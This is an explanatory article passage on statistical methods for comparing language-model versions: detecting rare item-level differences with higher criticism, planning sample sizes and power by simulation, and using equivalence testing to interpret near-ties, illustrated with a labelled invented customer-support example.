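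The next table compares the power of the four tests on 200 items, with ten trials per item. The maximum test can't work with ten trials, so its row uses 12. The figures for higher criticism are rough.

| Test | 10 items always right | 10 items right 80% of the time | 50 items right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | 72% | 37% | 71% |
| Maximum test (12 trials) | 100% | 53% | 14% |
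| Mixture test with the correct π and $p_1$ | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Higher criticism | 100% | 60–70% | about 50% |

The mixture test does best throughout, but only because it is given the correct π and $p_1$ in advance. Higher criticism needs neither number and comes fairly close when few items differ. When a quarter of the items differ slightly, the pooled count does better than higher criticism and is much simpler. Fisher's method, also popular, adds the logarithms of all the p-values. Donoho and Jin prove that it fails when differences are both rare and weak, because the many p-values that reflect only chance outweigh the few that reflect real differences.

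### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin also describe how rare and how weak a difference can be before every test fails. In their model, each of N items produces one z-score. Scores from no-difference items follow the standard bell curve, and scores from difference items follow the same curve shifted up by μ. The share of difference items and the size of the shift both depend on N:

$$\pi = N^{-\beta}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{2r\ln N}$$

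A larger β means rarer differences, and a larger r means stronger ones. The interesting cases have β between ½ and 1 and r between 0 and 1. In this range, too few items differ to move the average noticeably, and their scores are typically below the highest score that chance produces among the other items.

As N grows, the outcome depends on whether r lies above or below the *detection boundary*, which Yuri Ingster derived first:

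$$\rho(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34 \\[4pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1 \end{cases}$$

If r is above ρ(β), the best test's false alarm and miss rates both shrink towards zero. If r is below it, the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than ignoring the data. Higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above ρ(β), and it doesn't require knowing β or r. The maximum test needs r to exceed the second expression for every β, so it does as well as higher criticism when β is at least ¾ and worse when β is lower, meaning that differences are less rare.

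Detecting that some items differ is easier than finding out which ones. About half of the difference items, or roughly $N^{1-\beta}/2$, score above μ. About $N^{1-r}$ no-difference items also score that high by chance, ignoring factors that change slowly with N. In a large sample, the difference items above μ outnumber the no-difference items only if r > β, which is a much stricter condition than r > ρ(β). When r is between ρ(β) and β, an evaluator can be confident that a difference exists but cannot list most of the items responsible without including many that have no difference.

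One of Donoho and Jin's simulations falls in this region. They generated a million scores and shifted 1,000 of them by 2.04. About 23 ordinary scores and 21 shifted ones should exceed 4.07, which is twice the size of the shift. That total is 4.3 standard errors more than chance would produce, which is clear evidence that some scores were shifted. But about half of the 44 would be ordinary scores, and the other 979 shifted scores would be below 4.07, mixed in with the rest of the ordinary ones.

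A small evaluation can also detect a difference without showing which items have it. If the judge is right 80% of the time on ten of the 200 items, the mixture test detects this ability in about 80% of experiments. But a list of every item with eight or more right answers will contain about seven items with a real difference and ten that scored that high by luck. Fresh trials on those 17 items would soon separate most of the real differences from the lucky scores.

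### From the theory to binary answers

The boundary describes what happens as N grows without limit, and it is far too optimistic for an ordinary benchmark. For ten difference items in 200, the boundary is at a shift of 0.83 standard deviations. With ten trials per item, that corresponds to a judge who is right 63% of the time. Even the ideal test would have only about 18% power at that shift. Very large samples can also be too small for reliable detection. For one combination of β and r on the detectable side of the boundary, Donoho and Jin calculate that with ten billion tests the expected score at the most informative level is 2.29, below the approximate cutoff of 2.50.

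The number of trials per item also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that every test fails in large samples when fewer than about √N items differ and the number of trials per item is far below ln N. Too many perfect scores then occur by luck, so the tests fail even if the judge never errs on a difference item. When the number of trials is far above ln N, a boundary of the same shape as Donoho and Jin's applies. Ten trials on each of 200 items falls between these cases, since ln 200 is 5.3. Chan's *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (2023) covers the intermediate case, where the number of trials grows in proportion to ln N. Higher criticism is still optimal there, but the shape of the boundary depends on the kind of data.

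Chan also gives a condition under which the maximum test is good enough in large samples. For a judge who never errs, the condition amounts to $2^m > N$ with N items and m trials per item, so that luck produces fewer than one perfect score on average. For a judge who is right 80% of the time on difference items, 200 items would need about 28 trials each, or 5,600 in total instead of 2,000. The maximum test would then require 24 right answers on at least one item, and at least one of ten difference items would reach that number 98% of the time.

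With ten trials, an item's p-value can take only 11 values, so many items tie and the published cutoffs for higher criticism don't apply. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by checking a fixed grid of thresholds. A practical solution is to simulate 200 sets of ten coin tosses several thousand times, calculate the statistic each time, and use as the cutoff the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of the runs.

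Variation in the size of the real differences is less of a problem. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the theory to data that aren't normally distributed and to differences of unequal size. Higher criticism remains optimal under fairly mild conditions. In the extension closest to Donoho and Jin's model, the largest differences determine whether detection is possible.

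Paired benchmarks add another difficulty. Two equally good systems need not succeed half the time on an item, so the evaluator has to compare repeated answers from both. Suppose each system answers a question ten times, and one is always right while the other is always wrong. If the systems were equally good, the chance of that split in that direction would be 1 in 184,756. But on a typical one of the developer's date questions, the new version would be right seven times and the old one three times, for a one-sided p-value of 0.09. Fifty such questions among 1,000 would be hard to pick out individually.

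Some questions can't produce a small p-value. If 19 of the 20 answers are right, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Chan shows that higher criticism works better when it leaves out cases with too little data to reveal a difference. A benchmark evaluator could similarly drop questions on which nearly all or nearly none of the 20 answers are right. Dropping them doesn't bias the comparison, because the total number of right answers doesn't depend on which system gave them.

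A search of the preprint server arXiv found no language-model evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that used higher criticism. It did not cover maximum or mixture tests, or work published elsewhere. Papers on machine-written text do cite the method, including *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) and *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025). Detecting edits in a document is a similar problem, since a few altered sentences may be scattered among many untouched ones. Evaluators who want to try these tests need repeated answers to each question, such as the 20 per question that Hu and colleagues collected.

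## Planning the sample size and reading a null result

Suppose a company wants to replace the language model behind its customer-support assistant with a version that is cheaper to run. It plans to give both versions the same requests and check whether the new one solves fewer. The number of requests it needs depends on the difference share, which nobody knows yet, so the plan has to work for a range of shares.

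### The question, the requests and the guesses

The company first writes down its question, which is whether the new version solves a smaller proportion of customers' requests overall. (If it had promised that *no* kind of request would get worse, it would need separate tests by topic or by item.) The population is the requests that customers send. The company draws them at random from the last three months, taking one per conversation so that they are roughly independent. It has 5,000 requests whose answers a program can check, so the result will apply only to requests of that sort.

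From past updates, the engineers guess that a bad change affects between 1% and 10% of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests from 70% to 30%. They choose a two-sided test at α = 5% and aim for 80% power, although a company that worries more about missing a bad change than about a false alarm could reasonably pick a higher α.

### What a pilot can measure

The company first runs the old version twice on 200 requests, and the two runs disagree on 20 of them, or 10%. This estimates how often chance alone produces a disagreement, which the company needs to know to plan the sample size.

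This estimate is rough because 20 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate from about 6.5% to 15%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a margin for this uncertainty. The margin can be large. If 5% of requests are affected and each version answers once, the test needs about 2,400 requests when luck causes 10% disagreement and about 3,400 when it causes 15%.

The pilot provides much less information about the difference share. If 5% of requests were affected, the old and new versions would disagree on about 25 of the 200 instead of 20, and chance alone can shift that count by more than four in either direction.

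Suppose an engineer reads all the answers and could recognise an affected request without fail, but finds none. A share π produces no affected requests in n with probability $(1-\pi)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still plausible:

$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 requests the bound is 1.5%, but the engineer can't recognise every affected request. The old version succeeds and the new one fails on only 49% of them (0.7 × 0.7), so an engineer who looks for that pattern needs to double the bound to about 3%, even if the pattern never occurs by chance in unaffected requests.

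Reaching 80% power would require about 6,200 requests if the share is 3%, about 23,000 if it is 1.5%, and about 200,000 if it is 0.5%. A null result in the pilot is compatible with all three shares.

A pilot that does find an effect can also mislead, because it may overstate the effect by chance. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) guards against this by repeating its power analysis with smaller effects. At the effect size estimated from the pilot, 524 observations gave 96% power. At three-quarters of that effect, the same number gave 79%, and at half of it, 1,310 observations gave 87%. At a quarter, no sample size in the range tested was large enough.

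### Simulating the planned test

The company can now estimate its test's power by simulation. A program generates results under a chosen difference share, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated power is the fraction of repetitions in which the test finds the loss.

```
function power(N, K, share):
    found = 0
    repeat 10,000 times:
        for each of N requests:
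            with probability share:        # affected request
                old = 0.7,  new = 0.3
            otherwise, with probability 0.2:   # luck decides
                old = 0.5,  new = 0.5
            otherwise:                     # same result every time
                old = 1,  new = 1
            D = (successes in K tries at rate new
                 - successes in K tries at rate old) / K
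        z = mean(D) / (standard deviation(D) / sqrt(N))
        if z < -1.96:  found = found + 1
    return found / 10,000
```

N is the number of requests, and K is the number of answers per request from each version. The second branch reproduces the pilot's 10% disagreement, since two tries at a 50% success rate differ half the time. The program counts only significant results in the right direction. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends this, and also recommends computing power over a range of plausible values instead of one.

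The table gives the power that such a simulation should return, to within a point or two. The figures come from the normal approximation.

| Difference share | 1,000 requests | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000, three answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% | 14% | 23% | 32% |
| 2% | 12% | 19% | 40% | 68% | 82% |
| 5% | 44% | 72% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
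| Weighted average | 36% | 49% | 64% | 75% | 81% |

### Averaging over the difference share

The last row of the table shows the *expected power*, or *assurance*, which is a weighted average of the power at each share. The engineers weight each share by how plausible they find it, here 20% for a share of 1%, 30% each for 2% and 5%, and 20% for 10%. If they assumed a share of 10% alone, they would calculate that about 720 requests give 80% power, but that assumption is optimistic.

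The optimist's 720 requests have an expected power of only 30%. Planning for a share of 5% takes 2,400 requests and raises expected power to 52%. With one answer per request, the company would need about 13,500 requests to reach 80%, but it has 5,000. Collecting three answers to each of those 5,000 requests would raise expected power to 81%.

Asking each question more than once helps here for the same reason as in the developer's benchmark. In Miller's worked example, asking ten times instead of once reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

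Expected power averages over very different cases, so the company should look at the whole column as well as its last row. If only 1% of requests are affected, the chosen design still misses the loss two times in three. The pilot's results are also uncertain. If luck causes 15% disagreement instead of 10%, power at a share of 2% falls from 82% to 67%, and five answers per request would raise it to 86%.

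### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the main run, the company writes down the test, α, the number of requests and answers, and any topics it will examine separately. It also has to settle on the prompt and the program that checks the answers, because these can affect the score more than the model does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, with no change in the model's output. Zhuang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, while the largest change from compression in their pilot was 3.2 points.

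Zhuang and colleagues also suggest committing to an upper limit on the disagreement rate. After the run, anyone can compare this limit with the observed rate to check whether the stated power was realistic.

Kübler and colleagues recommend saving money by leaving out items on which the two model versions are unlikely to disagree. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the items whose results changed. This approach suits detecting a general loss of quality. It is riskier when a fault might affect requests that the old version handled easily, because the rule could remove the items that test those requests.

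### What the software can represent

Most current tools describe a comparison by its overall result and leave out how the difference is spread over the items. Chandrahas's evalci package takes the two models' accuracies and, optionally, a correlation for shared difficulty, which its author calls simplified and only indicative. Kotawala's llm-power takes either two accuracies and a correlation, or the two counts of discordant items. Neither documents a setting for the share of items on which the models really differ.

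This is easy to work around for a pooled test with one answer per item, because the share affects power only through the two discordant counts. For a share of 5%, entering the same counts as in the developer's benchmark, 72 and 52 discordant items per 1,000, gives the 2,400 requests.

The workaround can't represent a design with three answers per request or a test that looks for a few extreme items. Llm-power can also estimate power by redrawing from real results, but if the pilot contains no affected requests, neither will the redrawn samples.

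Older general-purpose calculators can lead users to underestimate the sample size for paired data. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the test needs 1,028 items. Kotawala shows that G\*Power and R's pwr package return 736 per model, and that a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gets 515, about half the required number. The calculators correctly solve the unpaired problem, but this adjustment is wrong for their output.

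Power software handles forced-choice tests better because it can use the guessing model. The functions in sensR's *Sensory discrimination power analysis* take the proportion of discriminators as an input, which equals π if the judge never misses a real difference. For a weaker judge, the user can enter $\pi(p_1-g)/(1-g)$ instead. For example, if 10% of items have a real difference and the judge is right on 80% of them, the user would enter 6% when $g = 1/2$. The package can also find a sample size beyond which power stays at or above the target.

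A simulation can represent any of these designs. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduces sk-power, a Python library for simulating evaluations and estimating their minimum detectable effects. The R package Spower, listed on R Observatory, handles general simulations and includes expected power.

The closest precedent for assuming that a share of items show no difference is Card and colleagues' analysis of machine translation. Their simulation assumes that swapping the two systems' translations doesn't change the score for a fixed share of sentences, which they estimate at 9% to 19%. But the effects for all the other sentences come from a single, roughly bell-shaped distribution, so the simulation doesn't separate real differences from luck.

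### Why a null result does not establish equality

Suppose listeners try to pick the real recording in 300 pairs and get 156 right, or 52%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 26% of the time, so the result is far from significant. But it doesn't show that the synthetic recordings are indistinguishable from the real ones.

The standard error is 2.9 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true score is

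$$0.52 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{300}} \approx 0.567$$

If about 13% of the pairs contained a clue, a listener who caught every clue and guessed on the rest would score 56.7%. The test therefore can't rule out that one pair in eight contains a clue that listeners always catch. If listeners are right on only 80% of the pairs with a clue, as many as 22% of the pairs could contain one.

A power calculation is informative when it uses a difference that would have mattered, chosen without looking at the result. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the finished test's own result. A judge with a true score of 52% would pass this 300-trial test about 16% of the time, but that figure doesn't explain the null result because it only restates the observed score. A result just at the edge of significance always gives an "observed power" of about 50%, and any weaker result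 gives less.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a power calculation for a controller meant to make language-model agents more reliable. Each benchmark had 60 tasks, and even if none got worse, at least six had to improve for the exact test to detect a gain. If the controller truly improved 5% of tasks, the test would have detected the gain 7.9% of the time, and 80% power would have required 157 tasks. The agents also made too few errors to reach the six-task threshold even if the controller corrected all of them, so a null result was close to certain whether or not it worked.

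### Equivalence testing

To show that two systems are alike, an evaluator has to reverse the usual null hypothesis and assume at first that the true difference is larger than a *margin* m, the largest difference that would not matter. The evaluator then runs one test to rule out a loss greater than m and another to rule out a gain greater than m. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that the systems are equivalent within the margin. This procedure, called *two one-sided tests* (TOST), gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

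For a paired benchmark with one answer per item, 80% power when there is truly no difference takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2\, p_{\text{disc}}}{m^2} \approx \frac{8.56\,p_{\text{disc}}}{m^2}$$

The 1.28 replaces the usual 0.84 because the result can now fail on either side, and each side may fail only 10% of the time. With 10% disagreement, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,100 items and a margin of 1 point about 8,600. A small true difference increases the number of items needed because it uses up part of the margin.

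Singh's tables of required sample sizes for compressed models use 0.84 in the formula, which makes the sizes too small for 80% power. For two models that disagree on 17.66% of items, the formula gives 2,730 items for a 2-point margin, but that many would achieve only 60% power, and 80% takes about 3,780. Singh's point that the requirement depends on how often the models disagree still holds. Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of MMLU questions but only about 5% of the much harder GPQA questions, so showing equivalence on GPQA takes fewer items.

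Sensory scientists call the corresponding forced-choice procedure *similarity testing*. In sensR's *Sensory discrimination sample size calculation*, the user specifies the proportion of discriminators that the test should rule out and a smaller proportion that counts as similar. In the package's example, ruling out 20% when the true proportion is 10% takes about 600 two-alternative trials. If the true proportion is zero, about 150 trials are enough. Ruling out a perfectly detectable difference on 5% of pairs takes about 2,500 trials even if all the pairs are indistinguishable, and ruling out one on 1% takes about 62,000.

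Whether two systems count as equivalent depends largely on the margin chosen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five methods for selecting which parts of a language model process each word. With a margin of 0.02 in the model's prediction error, 5 of the 10 pairs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all 10 were. The study also included a design that differed by 0.033, and the test detected the difference. A control like this is good evidence that the measurement was sensitive enough to detect some real differences.

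*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its main margin at 5 points because the leading models were 30 to 48 points ahead of the next group. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. That reason is fair for choosing between groups of models, but a user who depends on one kind of question might want a much smaller margin.

A difference between two systems can be statistically significant and still small enough for them to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared puzzles in English and Korean and found all twelve tested models equivalent across the two languages within 10 points, although four of them showed a significant difference of up to 4.8 points. An average difference of 4.8 points could mean that a model solves every puzzle of a kind that makes up just under 5% of the set in one language and none of them in the other. An equivalence margin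 on the average limits only the share of items affected multiplied by the average effect on them.

An equivalence test's chance of success is worth checking in advance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) calculated beforehand that one of its tests would have only a 19% chance of ruling out an effect as large as the margin if the true effect was zero, or 52% without an adjustment to the confidence interval, so some inconclusive results were expected.

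### What published near-ties exclude

Singh examined 16 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin set in advance or with results for each item on the tasks in question. Five came with too little information for any numerical assessment. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the evidence given, but doesn't call any of them false.

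In one of Singh's comparisons, two methods of 4-bit compression scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 GSM8K problems, averaged over five versions of each. The averages differ by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of results changed from right to wrong between the first method and the second, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.24 to +1.34 points. A 40-point loss on one problem in twenty would lower the average by 2 points, which is within that interval, so this evaluation can't rule it out.

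Kotawala's counts are enough to do the same calculation for three pairs of models that would look practically tied on a leaderboard. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that the questions are independent.

| Pair and benchmark | Questions | Only the first right | Only the second right | Gap in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo and calme-2.4-rys-78b, MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 32 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
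| Arcee-Blitz and Homer-Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,449 | 1,439 | 0.08 | −0.65 to 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B, WinoGrande | 1,267 | 121 | 120 | 0.08 | −1.9 to 2.1 |

The pairs have almost the same gap, but the evidence for equivalence varies in strength. The first pair is equivalent within a quarter of a point and the second within one point. The third narrowly fails the equivalence test even with a margin of 2 points. The second pair's scores are further apart within single subjects than they are overall.

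### What a report should give

Kotawala's checklist for comparisons includes the number of items, the minimum detectable effect, any correction for multiple tests and the raw results for each item. Singh adds a margin declared in advance and the number of items that changed in each direction. When a difference may be rare, readers also need to know how often a system's results on the same item differ between runs, and how large a loss on a small share of items could go undetected.

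For the company, a report with these quantities might look like this:

| Quantity | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Items and how the company chose them | 5,000 requests, drawn at random from those with checkable answers |
| Answers per item | 3 from each version |
| Fixed before the run | Prompt, checking program, one test at α = 5%, margin of 1 point |
| Disagreement between two runs of the old version | 10% |
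| Requests on which one version did better | Old version 355, new version 333 |
| Minimum detectable effect with 80% power | 0.7 points on average |
| Measured difference and 90% interval | −0.2 points, from −0.6 to +0.2 |
| Hidden loss still possible | 40 points on 1.6% of requests, or complete failure on 0.6% |
| Raw data | Every result, with the request's topic |

The difference isn't significant, and the two versions are equivalent within the 1-point margin. If the assistant handles 100,000 requests a month, the new version could still fail on about 600 that the old one would have solved.
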